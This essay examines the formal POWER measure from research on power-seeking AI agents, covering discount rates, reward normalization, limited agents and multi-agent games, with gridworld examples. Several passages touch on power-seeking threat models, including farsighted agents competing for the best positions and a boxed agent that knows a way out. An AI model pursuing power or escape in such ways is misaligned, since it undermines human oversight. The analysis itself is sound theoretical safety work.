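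POWER is easier to compare at γ = 1, where only long-run reward counts. Because POWER is continuous in γ, an action that leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1.

The discount rate γ may have to be very close to 1 before an agent has more POWER on the way to a large hall than it would have in a smaller one. If the agent has to walk down a corridor for ℓ steps to reach a hall with four locking rooms, its POWER is (1−γ^ℓ) × 1/2 + γ^ℓ × 4/5. This exceeds 2/3, its POWER in a hall with two locking rooms, once γ^ℓ exceeds 5/9. That requires a γ above 0.556 for a corridor of one step, 0.943 for ten steps, and 0.9994 for a thousand.

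Two states with equal POWER at γ = 1 can differ at lower discount rates. The start of the corridor and the four-room hall at its end both have a POWER of 4/5 at γ = 1, but the hall has higher POWER at every lower γ.

### Three meals or two destinations

Suppose one airline passenger can choose among three meals but not where the plane lands, while another gets no choice of meal but can choose between two destinations. In an MDP, the first passenger's position corresponds to a state A with three possible next states, which all lead to the same terminal state. The second's corresponds to a state B that offers a choice of two terminal states. Rewards are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution.

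From A, the agent gets the best of three rewards at the next step, which averages 3/4. After that it gets the terminal state's reward, which averages 1/2. So the POWER of A is

(1−γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2 = 3/4 − γ/4

B is the hall with two locking rooms again, so its POWER is 2/3 whatever the discount rate. The two POWER values are equal when γ/4 = 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12, which gives γ = 1/3.

| γ | POWER of A (three meals) | POWER of B (two destinations) |
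|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.667 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

Both verdicts are correct, because the passenger with three meals has more control over the next few hours and the other passenger has more control over the next few years.

A value of γ also means little unless we know how long a step lasts. An agent with a γ of 0.9 is very impatient if a step is a minute, but fairly patient if a step is a year.

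The result about copied lists of visit distributions holds at every discount rate, so some comparisons don't depend on γ. It doesn't settle whether A or B has more POWER, because every route from A passes through a meal first and neither list contains a copy of the other. At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues need only compare the long-run lists. B's list has two visit distributions and A's has one, so B has at least as much POWER as A for most reward distributions. They describe the condition that works at every γ as hard to satisfy, while many more environments meet the condition for γ = 1. This makes it tempting to rely on the comparison at γ = 1, where the meals have no effect.

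### Moves that the agent can undo

Suppose that all rewards lie between b and c, and that an agent can get from state s to state s′, or back, in one step with certainty. Then

| POWER(s,γ) − POWER(s′,γ) | ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

To see why, suppose s has more POWER. An agent at s′ can always begin by walking to s. This takes one step, with weight 1−γ, and the worst reward it could get on that step is b. For the remaining weight, γ, it does as well as an agent that started at s. Therefore

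POWER(s′,γ) ≥ (1−γ)b + γ × POWER(s,γ)

The gap between the two states is then at most (1−γ) × (POWER(s,γ) − b). Since POWER can't exceed c, this is at most (1−γ)(c − b).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1−γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. If getting back takes k steps, the bound becomes 1−γ^k, so at γ = 0.999 the gap from ten steps away is at most about 0.01.

For a very farsighted agent, only irreversible steps change POWER much. Walking out of the hall through a door that locks lowers POWER by 1/6 at every discount rate, but walking out through an ordinary door barely lowers it if γ is near 1. Similarly, a millionaire who has left her wallet at home loses a good deal of power over the next five minutes but hardly any over the next ten years.

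The result holds only if the way back is certain to be open. If there is a one in ten chance that it has closed for good, part of the loss can remain no matter how farsighted the agent is.

### POWER on a map

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for agents in gridworlds, with help from Simon Suo on the code and concepts. The agent can stay put or move up, down, left or right where no wall blocks it. Harris sampled many reward functions, each of which gave every cell an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Harris then calculated each cell's optimal value under each reward function and averaged these values to get the cell's POWER.

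On a three-by-three board, POWER is highest in the centre, from which the agent can reach any cell in at most two steps. From a corner, it needs four steps to reach the opposite corner.

In a maze with γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends, and it is about the same at every junction, wherever the junction is. The limit at γ = 0 explains this pattern. An agent at a dead end can stay or leave, so it has two choices for its next cell and its POWER is close to 2/3. In a corridor it has three choices and a POWER of about 3/4, and at a junction of three passages it has four choices and a POWER of about 4/5.

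At γ = 0.99, the highest POWER is in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. From the first, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right corner, while from the second, more central one, it can reach any cell in at most 7. The shortsighted agent has about equal POWER at both junctions, but the farsighted agent has more at the second. POWER shifted in the same way between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in an irregular gridworld of 220 cells.

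As the agent becomes more farsighted, the differences in POWER between cells become tiny, because the agent can undo every move in these mazes. Harris describes POWER as becoming more concentrated, which is true of the ranking of cells. In a row of three cells, for example, an agent in the middle can go straight to the best cell and stay, so its POWER is 3/4 at every γ. An agent at an end can stay there, stop in the middle, or pass through the middle to the far end, and the best of these is worth (16 + γ + γ²)/24 on average.

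| γ | POWER in the middle | POWER at either end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.6671 | 0.0829 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6979 | 0.0521 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.7379 | 0.0121 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.7488 | 0.0012 |

In Harris's animation of the maze, each frame's colours run from its lowest POWER to its highest, so a gap of 0.001 can look as large as a gap of 0.08. At γ = 1, all n cells of such a maze would have the same POWER, n/(n+1), because the agent can reach the best cell from anywhere.

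Harris takes the concentration as a hint that farsighted agents might compete for the few best cells, though he adds that experiments with a single agent can't settle this. The shrinking gap weakens the hint, because an agent that can always walk back to the middle loses very little by standing elsewhere, unless another agent can block its way.

Harris also writes that POWER always increases with γ, which is true in his gridworlds but not in general. In his gridworlds the agent can stay in any cell, so a farsighted agent can follow a shortsighted agent's route and pause at random along the way, giving each cell the same share of the weight as the shortsighted agent does. It therefore never does worse. But the POWER of the passenger with three meals falls from 3/4 to 1/2 as γ rises, because the passenger can't keep eating the best meal forever.

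### A baby and an adult

A commenter on the post asked whether babies would have more POWER than adults, since every decision in a finite life closes off some others. Harris agreed with the reasoning and proposed an experiment in which the agent enters a "death" state after a fixed number of turns and never leaves it.

Whether a baby or an adult has more POWER depends on the discount rate γ. Suppose a step is a year, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a baby could with certainty grow into the position of a particular adult in 20 years. The argument about moves that an agent can undo applies here, since it needs only the move in one direction, and it shows that the baby's POWER is at least γ²⁰ times the adult's. At γ = 0.999, this lower bound is 98% of the adult's POWER, and the baby may well have more POWER than the adult because it could also grow into many other adults. At γ = 0.5, the lower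 bound is about a millionth of the adult's POWER, and the adult probably has far more POWER because a baby can't do much in the next year or two.

If an agent is certain to die, its positions can differ in POWER only when γ is below 1. At γ = 1, every position has the same POWER, the expected reward of the death state, because the agent spends all but a vanishing share of an infinite future dead.

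### Whose discount rate?

Turner and colleagues treat the discount rate γ as a property of the agent. They criticize a rival measure, empowerment, which is based on how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes n steps later. They object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate.

But an agent's behaviour in one environment doesn't reveal its discount rate. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function R and discount rate γ, and for any other rate γ′ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reward function R′ with exactly the same optimal policies at γ′. They construct it as

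R′(s) = V*_R(s,γ) − γ′ × max over actions a of E[ V*_R(s′,γ) ]

This choice makes the optimal value of every state at γ′ the same as it was at γ.

For example, in the hall with two locking rooms, if the goal is to be in the left room and γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 9 in the hall, 10 in the left room and 0 in the right room. To get the same values at γ′ = 0.5, the reward has to be 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 in the hall, 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the left room and 0 in the right room. An impatient agent with this new goal goes left, just like the patient agent with the old one.

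The patient and impatient agents would act differently in another environment. Suppose the agent can stay in the hall, and a passage with a reward of 0 separates the hall from the left room. The patient agent gets nothing in the hall and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 by leaving, so it leaves. The impatient agent gets 4/(1−0.5) = 8 by staying and only 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5 by leaving, so it stays.

The construction also works for a whole reward distribution. If we rebuild every goal, each state's POWER at γ′ is its old POWER multiplied by (1−γ′)/(1−γ), so the ranking of states doesn't change. At γ = 0.2, the passenger with three meals has a POWER of 0.7 and the one with two destinations has 0.667. After we rebuild the goals for γ′ = 0.9, these become 0.0875 and 0.0833. However, the rebuilt rewards are no longer IID. Each terminal state's reward is an eighth of what it was, and a meal's reward now depends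 on the reward at the destination.

Researchers have to choose the discount rate and the reward distribution together. Uniform IID rewards describe different goals at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, because γ determines how much delayed rewards contribute to value.

If power is an ability that need not be used, there is a good case for letting the person who measures it choose γ. An heir who becomes impatient may stop caring about the estate he will inherit in 20 years, but he will be able to do just as much with it. His own discount rate reflects how much he values the estate now. To measure his power, we can ask what he could achieve within a month or 30 years, and report POWER at several discount rates, as Harris does in his maps.

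The goals in a distribution can also have different discount rates. For example, growing an oak wood needs a γ closer to 1 than getting lunch does. The same construction can turn both into goals with a single rate while keeping their optimal values. But with rewards between 0 and 1, those values can reach 100 at γ = 0.99 and only 2 at γ = 0.5, so the oak wood would count for far more than lunch in the average unless we rescaled them.

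## Reward scale, zero point and normalization

To make an oak wood and a lunch count equally, someone has to decide how large the rewards for each goal should be. The agent's behaviour can't determine these sizes, because if we multiplied every reward for the oak wood by 100, the best way to grow one wouldn't change, but the oak wood would count 100 times as much in the average.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the changes to a reward function that never affect which policies are optimal. These are multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, adding the same constant to all of them, and applying an adjustment called potential shaping. All three can still change optimal value.

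Economists have long had the same difficulty comparing people's utilities. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, between beer and vodka. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so we can't tell from their utility functions alone whether Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's.

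### Rescaling all the goals, or only one

Rescaling every goal in the same way is harmless. Suppose we replace each reward function R in the distribution by kR + c, where k is positive. The agent now collects k times as much as before, plus c at every step, so its optimal value becomes kV* + c/(1−γ). Subtracting the present reward, kR(s) + c, leaves k(V* − R(s)) + γc/(1−γ). After multiplication by (1−γ)/γ, this gives

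new POWER = k × old POWER + c

Every state's POWER changes in the same way, so the ranking of states doesn't change.

Rescaling the rewards for only one goal can change how states compare in POWER without changing what the agent does. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, to be in the library and to be in the kitchen, and each gives a reward of 1 in its own room and 0 elsewhere. The agent can't leave either room once it enters. Each room then has a POWER of 0.5. If we multiply the rewards for the kitchen goal by 100, the kitchen's POWER rises to 50 and the library's stays at 0.5, but the agent still goes to whichever room its goal rewards.

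Adding a constant to one goal's rewards matters less, because it changes every position's POWER by the same amount. If we add 100 to every state's reward under the library goal, which has a probability of one half, both rooms gain 50 and the gap between them stays the same. To compare positions by POWER, we therefore need a common unit for the goals, but not a common zero.

### Finding a common unit

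The simplest remedy is to require every reward to lie between 0 and 1. This limits how much any goal can contribute, but it doesn't make goals count equally. If the library goal gives a reward of 0.01 and the kitchen goal gives 1, the kitchen still has 100 times as much POWER as the library. The bound is enough only if the relative sizes of the rewards are already meaningful.

Another remedy is to stretch each goal so that its worst state has a reward of 0 and its best has a reward of 1:

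R′(s) = (R(s) − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

The zero-one rule, as economists call it, rescales each goal's rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version for comparing moral theories. The rule changes POWER even when rewards are uniform and IID. In the environment with a hall and two locking rooms, the middle of the three rewards becomes a number that averages 1/2. The hall has the highest reward for a third of goals, and the better room then gets the middle reward. For the other goals, the better room gets 1. The hall's POWER therefore rises from 2/3 to 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, while each locking room's POWER stays at 1/2.

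Stretching assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for every goal, so the result depends on extreme states, including ones the agent can never reach. Suppose the kitchen goal also gives a reward of −99 in a pit that no path leads to. After stretching, the kitchen has a reward of 1 and the library 0.99, so the gap between them is a hundredth of what it was, even though the pit doesn't affect what the agent can do.

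*Statistical normalization methods* makes a similar objection using moral theories. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With a murderer at her door, she could save her family by lying. If both theories are normalized to the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie, even though she is nearly sure that the theory forbidding it is false.

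The article's preferred method is to give every theory the same variance, which measures how far its values spread around their mean. For POWER, this would mean dividing each goal's rewards by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The article also discusses scaling by the distance from the mean to the best or worst option, an idea taken from remarks by Andrew Sepielli and Amartya Sen, and scaling by the average distance from the median.

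The table shows how much the choice of normalization matters in an environment with 100 states. Each goal initially gives a reward of 1 in the states that satisfy it and 0 in the others. We then rescale the rewards until the quantity at the head of the column equals 1. Each entry is the resulting difference in reward between a state that satisfies the goal and one that doesn't.

| Goal | Range | Best minus mean | Mean minus worst | Standard deviation | Average distance from median |
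|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in one particular state | 1 | 1.01 | 100 | 10.05 | 100 |
| Avoid one particular state | 1 | 100 | 1.01 | 10.05 | 100 |
| Be in one half of the states | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Normalizing rewards by the distance from the mean to the best state gives the goal of avoiding one state about 99 times the weight of the goal of being in one state. Using the worst state instead reverses the weights. The two goals are mirror images, and it is hard to see why either should count for more, so the article rejects both methods.

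Normalizing by range and normalizing by standard deviation treat the mirror images alike but give different results for the third goal. Suppose one locked room satisfies only the goal of being in one particular state, another satisfies only the goal of being in one half of the states, and these two goals are equally likely. If the goals have equal ranges, both rooms have a POWER of 0.5. If they have equal standard deviations, the first room has a POWER of about 5 and the second has 1.

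### Should every goal have an equal say?

The argument for variance starts from what the article calls "equal say", the idea that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. A theory that rates all options the same has no influence, so the article measures a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory. Ordinary straight-line distance leads to equal variances. Counting only the largest difference on any option leads to equal ranges, and adding up the differences leads to equal average distances from the median. The article also derives equal variances from an argument about voting power, and tentatively concludes that variance is the best of these measures.

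This case for variance depends on weighting the options, either equally or in some other way. In an MDP, the options are states. If a more detailed model splits the one state that satisfies the first goal in the table into 99 copies, half of the 198 states now satisfy that goal. The goal's entry under standard deviation falls from about 10 to 2, although the goal has not changed, while the range is unaffected. A post on the Alignment Forum, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, lists indifference to such cloning among its requirements. Of the five methods it compares, only scaling by the range meets this requirement.

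Goals that give every state the same or nearly the same reward are a problem for all these methods. If every state has a reward of 0.5, the spread is zero, so it can't be used as a divisor. The article leaves such a goal unchanged, which is harmless here because a constant reward adds the same amount to every state's POWER. But if one state has a reward of 0.501 instead, stretching the goal to the full range multiplies the 0.001 difference by 1,000.

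One could also divide each goal's optimal values by the best value attainable from any state. The oak wood, whose value can reach 100, and lunch, whose value can reach 2, would then both have a maximum of 1. This measures what share of the best possible result an agent can get, which is a natural way to think about ability. It also corrects for differences in how long an agent can stay in a goal state. At γ = 0.9, the goal of being in a room has a best value of 10, while the goal of being in a hall with locking doors has a best value of 1, because nobody can be there for more than one step.

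But a share of the best possible value is meaningful only if the goal's reward has a natural zero. Under the kitchen goal, the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the library. If we add 99 to both, the rewards become 100 and 99, and an agent in the library goes from getting 0% of the best possible value to getting 99%. The lack of a natural zero also affected the scaling of the attainable utility penalty.

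The unit has to be the same at every state. If we divided each goal's value at a state by the best value attainable from that same state, power would always be 1, and a prisoner would have as much power as anyone else. The article similarly distinguishes normalizing within each decision from normalizing across all of them. It favors the second, partly because normalizing within each decision can't represent one decision as having higher stakes than another.

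The article also discusses an objection to equal say itself, which is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps we should represent it that way. This objection is more convincing when the average represents the expected value of a position to an agent that will learn its goal later. If a hospital is equally likely to have to treat a heart attack or a sprained ankle, it should prepare mainly for the heart attack. Giving both goals the same variance would hide how much more is at stake with the heart attack.

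The objection is weaker when we ask what someone could do for goals they will never have, because there may then be no fact about how the stakes of one goal compare with those of another. Normalization supplies a convention for comparing them, and anyone who reports a POWER value should also report the convention.

### Where zero is

Even when all goals share a unit, adding a constant to every reward shifts POWER, so a POWER of 0 doesn't mean an agent has no power. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. If we subtract 1/2 from every reward, its POWER becomes 0, and if we add 1 instead, it becomes 1.5.

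| Rewards uniform between | Terminal state | Hall with two locking rooms | Junction with three locking rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.667 | 1.75 |

On the middle scale, the hall has a third more POWER than the terminal state, but on the bottom scale it has only a ninth more. Such ratios mean as little as the claim that 20°C is twice as warm as 10°C. Comparing differences is more informative, because the junction's lead over the terminal state is 1.5 times the hall's lead on all three scales.

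A more serious fault is that POWER can rank a state with no choices above one with several, and moving the zero for all goals together doesn't correct this. In an endless corridor where the agent has no choices but every state gives a reward of 0.9 for every goal, its POWER is 0.9. At a junction with three terminal states and rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, its POWER is only 0.75, even though it can choose where to spend the rest of its time. Subtracting 1/2 from every reward lowers these figures to 0.4 and 0.25, so the corridor still has the higher POWER. That higher figure reflects the agent's good fortune in getting a high reward whatever its goal, rather than any control over what happens.

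POWER leaves out the reward for the present step, but the reward one step later can still reverse a ranking. For example, the lobby leads to a hall with four locking rooms. At γ = 0.9 and with uniform IID rewards, the lobby has a POWER of 0.77 and the hall has 0.8. If every goal instead gives the hall a reward of 1, no optimal policy changes, because an agent from the lobby has to pass through the hall exactly once. But the lobby's POWER rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 while the hall's stays at 0.8, so the lobby now ranks higher even though it offers the same four rooms one step later.

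This is a case of potential shaping, which assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the potentials of the later states cancel, and as Gleave and colleagues explain, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The value of every policy from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. But POWER is used to compare different starting states, and their values can change by different amounts.

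If rewards can depend on moves as well as states, shaping can make the optimal value the same in every state. In the hall with two locking rooms, the goal of being in the left room has optimal values of 9 in the hall, 10 in the left room and 0 in the right room at γ = 0.9. With these values as the potentials, staying in the left room earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, walking there from the hall earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and walking from the hall to the right room earns −9. The agent should still go left, but the optimal value is 0 in all three states. Turner and colleagues attach rewards only to states, which excludes this example but not the one with the lobby.

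*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when the first can be turned into the second by positive scaling, potential shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. So even an agent's complete ranking of policies doesn't determine how good one starting point is compared with another.

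### Separating control from good fortune

One way to remove good fortune is to subtract what an agent could get without knowing its goal. Let the agent choose a single policy for all goals, and find the one with the highest average value. The difference is

((1−γ)/γ) × ( E[ V*_R(s,γ) ] − max over policies π of E[ V^π_R(s,γ) ] )

Decision theorists call such a difference the expected value of perfect information, which is the most reward an agent should give up to learn its goal before it acts. It is only an illustration here, and Turner and colleagues don't propose it as a definition of power.

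The second term is easy to calculate, because the best policy for an agent that doesn't know its goal is the best policy for the average reward function.

| Position | POWER | Best result without knowing the goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor that pays 0.9 for every goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Terminal state, uniform rewards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Junction with three locking rooms, uniform rewards | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
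| Ledge above the valley | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lobby, uniform rewards, γ = 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| The same lobby, if the hall always pays 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The corridor and the terminal state now both score 0, and the junction scores 0.25. On the ledge from the earlier example, an agent that doesn't know its goal should jump into the valley for a guaranteed 0.6, so the ledge scores 0.2, not 0.3. The lobby's score is the same whatever reward the hall gives, and it is below the hall's 0.3.

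With IID rewards, every policy has the same average result, so the subtraction lowers every state's POWER by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking only when some states are better than others on average.

Shaping can't change the difference, because it adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given state, including the two that we compare. A construction by Skalse and colleagues leads to the same quantity. They replace each reward function with a standard version so that shaping doesn't affect comparisons between reward functions. One of their methods fixes a policy π and uses π's values as the potentials. Under the adjusted rewards, the optimal value of a state is V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s), the advantage of the best policy over π. If π is the best policy for the average reward function, averaging this advantage over goals and rescaling it gives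 the difference above.

The units of the goals still matter, but one inflated goal can no longer dominate. With the two goals from before, a hall that leads to the library and the kitchen has a POWER of 1. An agent that doesn't know its goal can get 0.5 on average, so the difference is 0.5. If we multiply the kitchen goal by 100, POWER rises to 50.5, but the agent that doesn't know its goal can now get 50 on average by going to the kitchen, so the difference is still 0.5. Shrinking a goal can reduce the difference, which falls to 0.005 if the kitchen goal gives a reward of only 0.01.

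The strongest objection to this definition is that it ignores abilities that help with every goal. Suppose a vault contains enough money to give a reward of 1 at every later step, whatever the goal, and an agent that doesn't open it gets 0 forever. Someone with the key has a POWER of 1, and someone without it has 0. The difference is 0 for both, because a person with the key should open the vault even without knowing the goal. If money is a form of power, a measure of power should be higher for the person with the key.

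We could instead subtract what the agent would get by acting at random. If the person with the key can either open the vault or walk away, acting at random gets them 0.5 on average, so the key scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The corridor still scores 0 and the junction 0.25. But if the modeller lists nine ways of walking away, a random action opens the vault only one time in ten, and the key scores 0.9. The score therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the actions, much as a standard deviation depends on how the modeller divides up the states.

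## Whose ability is measured: limited agents and other agents

The calculations so far assume that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. People and programs usually can't do this, so a measure based on optimal policies will sometimes overstate their power.

### The power to win the lottery

Turner and colleagues point out that it seems wrong to say a person has the power to win the lottery, even though there is a policy under which that person buys the winning ticket.

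Whether POWER gets this case wrong depends on how the model treats the draw. Suppose there are a million tickets. A winner chooses one of nine rooms and stays there for good, while a loser always ends up in the first room and stays there. Rewards are uniform and IID, and γ is close to 1. If the organisers draw the number after the sale, every ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, and the buyer's POWER is 0.5 + 0.4/1,000,000 = 0.5000004. If they sealed the number in an envelope before the sale, a buyer who can't see into the envelope faces the same lottery, but one particular ticket now leads to the nine rooms with certainty. The best policy buys that ticket, so the buyer's POWER is 0.9.

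The fault is therefore that POWER treats the agent as if it knew what every action leads to. POWER does already allow for chance in the transitions, as with the slippery floor.

TurnTrout's short 2020 talk *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities* gave a more dramatic example, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone. He argued that human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate every soldier who saw it. An optimal policy would begin with those twitches and then pursue its goal, so the victim's average optimal value is probably still high. One reader of the transcript replied "What?", and another found the idea plausible but hesitated to call it probable. The argument doesn't depend on the twitches. A loose floorboard with a tunnel under it would also raise the victim's POWER, even if the victim didn't know it was there.

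Under the same assumption, POWER doesn't count how much something helps an agent think. Someone who wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible needs many computers, but Filan (2021) remarked to Turner that the optimal policy is just to write down the correct digits. A computer, a library or a year of study therefore adds nothing to POWER if it only helps the agent work things out. Turner thought this was partly a separate problem, because the formal models leave out an agent's thinking about its own thinking.

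### Replacing the best policy with the agent's own

Turner and colleagues repair the definition with a function they call pol. It takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, which they describe informally as the best one that the agent knows about. POWER relative to pol is

POWER^pol(s,γ) = (1−γ) × E[ V_R^pol(s′,γ) ], with R drawn from D

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches by taking the action that pol gives for goal R, and V_R^pol(s′,γ) is the value, for R, of following the same policy from s′. (At γ = 1 the definition again uses a limit.) This is the earlier formula for POWER from the next step onward, with the value of the agent's own policy in place of the maximum. The result equals ordinary POWER if pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, and it can never be higher, because no policy does better than an optimal one.

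With the repair, a buyer who doesn't know the number in the envelope and picks a ticket at random has a POWER of 0.5000004, the same as if the draw came later.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment that has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, a number with about ten billion digits. Half of the starting actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. The right state leads to three terminal states. One action leads to the first, another leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third.

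An agent that learns by trying actions in a simulator soon reaches both terminal states on the left and the easy one on the right. But it has practically no chance of finding the two special actions, because even a billion tries per second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10²⁶.

Suppose there are five terminal states, rewards are IID and uniform on [0, 1], and γ = 1, so that only the terminal state's reward counts. An agent that knows nothing acts at random whatever its goal, so its expected reward is 1/2, the average for a single state. An agent that knows how to reach three of the terminal states can go to the best of them, for an average reward of 3/4. If it knows how to reach all five, its average reward is 5/6.

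| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER in the left state | POWER in the right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all but the two hidden terminal states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The same, and one of the two special actions | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The ranking of the left and right states depends on which actions the agent knows. An agent that doesn't know the special actions has a choice in the left state but not in the right state, where every action it knows leads to the same place. Going left therefore seeks more POWER relative to its pol. If the agent learns one special action, the two states tie. If it learns both, going right seeks more POWER, as it does for an optimal agent.

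The table also shows how knowledge can increase power. An agent that learns the two special actions raises its POWER at the start from 3/4 to 5/6 without moving.

### What the repair costs

Ordinary POWER describes a position regardless of who occupies it, so a child and a grandmaster who take over the same game of chess have the same POWER. POWER relative to pol also takes into account the particular agent in that position. This makes it clearly better for predicting what somebody will manage to do, but calculating it requires knowing what the agent knows and how it plans, in addition to the environment, the reward distribution and the discount rate.

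Some properties of POWER also fail for limited agents. With uniform IID rewards, no state could have a POWER below 1/2, and a hall with two locking doors always had more POWER than a locked room. Suppose someone has swapped the signs on the two doors and the person in the hall believes them. Whatever their goal, they walk into the worse room, which is worth 1/3 on average. The prisoner in the locked room, who has no choices to get wrong, has 1/2. The misled person may well be worse placed than the prisoner, but it sounds odd to say that the prisoner has more power.

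It is also unclear which policies to count as available. TurnTrout suggested imagining a learning algorithm of roughly human intelligence that takes a history of observations and a goal and returns a policy, then asking how well it does on average over many goals. He liked this partly because it makes sense even in a universe where everyone has only one possible course of action, since one can still ask what the algorithm would have done with a different goal. Ben Pace, in the audience, said that much depended on the notion of attainability, and that he didn't know how to tell which solutions a human could find. TurnTrout proposed limiting how much the algorithm has observed or how long it can search, but admitted that he had no clean answers.

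The limit we set can determine whether an agent counts as powerful. A prisoner who could work out the combination of a lock in an hour has little power if we allow ten minutes of thought, but much more if we allow two hours. A similar choice arises when people know what to do but wouldn't do it. If someone knows the route across a cliff but would freeze halfway, their POWER is high if pol returns the best policy they know, and low if it returns the policy they would carry out.

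Filan raised another difficulty after the talk. A program that has learned to play Atari games was produced by a learning algorithm, and nobody can simply give it a new goal. There may therefore be no fact about what it would do with a different goal, yet computing pol requires knowing this for every goal in the distribution. If we assume the program would keep playing as before, even an excellent player scores poorly on average. If we imagine retraining it for each goal, we measure the training process more than the program. TurnTrout replied that splitting a person into a goal and a method of pursuing it is a useful abstraction even if it isn't literally true. That is a fair answer for people, who do take up new goals, but the measure remains undefined for narrow machines until someone specifies how to change their goals.

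The repair also changes when an agent counts as gaining power. Rob Miles asked whether an agent in a box that has thought of a good plan for getting out doesn't already have the power it would have outside. By the argument about moves that an agent can undo, if getting out takes ten steps and is certain to work, the agent's POWER in the box is at least γ¹⁰ times its POWER outside. At γ = 0.999, that factor is over 99%, so leaving hardly increases the POWER of a farsighted agent that knows a way out. An agent that doesn't know a way out gains power when it discovers one or when somebody opens the box. TurnTrout replied similarly that an agent with consistent beliefs doesn't generally expect its power to grow, but sees it rise or fall when something surprises it.

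However, the agent's knowledge stays fixed within each calculation. The agent's pol assigns one policy to each goal, and the agent follows that policy forever. To represent a student who will know more after a year at university, a modeller has to include the student's knowledge in the description of each state.

### Other agents as part of the environment

Most of what people can do depends on what others will let them do. An MDP with a single agent treats other people as part of the environment, so they appear only through the transition probabilities. For example, a dictator can invade a neighbouring country because the action "order an invasion" leads, with high probability, to a state in which the army crosses the border. If the soldiers stop obeying, that probability drops. The dictator's POWER then drops too, which seems right even though nothing about the dictator has changed.

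It is less satisfactory when other people respond to what the agent wants. Put a guard in the hall, who operates the two locking doors. If he opens whichever door the agent asks for, the agent's POWER is 2/3. If he tosses a coin, it is 1/2. If he always opens the opposite door, it is 2/3 again, because an optimal agent asks for the door it doesn't want. (An agent that hasn't noticed the pattern gets 1/3, as with the swapped signs.)

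Suppose the guard knows the agent's goal and always opens the door to the worse room. The agent can then do no better than 1/3, whatever it asks for. But an MDP has the same transition probabilities for every goal, so it can't represent this guard unless the modeller adds the goal to the state. Single-agent POWER therefore tends to overstate an agent's abilities when its opponents know its goal.

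### POWER in games

Jacob Stavrianos, with Turner as his mentor, extended the definition to games with several players. He starts with a team that has to produce something together, where how well one member can do depends on the others. A member's POWER is highest if the others carry out that member's instructions and lowest if they sabotage the work. In most teams, though, the others pursue their own goals.

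His formal setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player has a type that determines that player's goal. The types come from a joint probability distribution that everyone knows. Each player learns only their own type, and then they all choose actions independently. A player's reward depends on their own type and on everyone's actions. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every type the player might have. With σ for the list of all the players' strategies, the POWER of player i is

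POWER(i,σ) = E over i's types of ( max over i's actions of E[ reward to i ] )

The inner expectation averages over what the other players may want, given i's own type, and what they may do as a result. The form is the same as before, except that there is no discount rate because everyone acts only once. Since types can be correlated, the model can now include the guard who wants the agent to end up in the worse room, and he limits the agent's POWER to 1/3.

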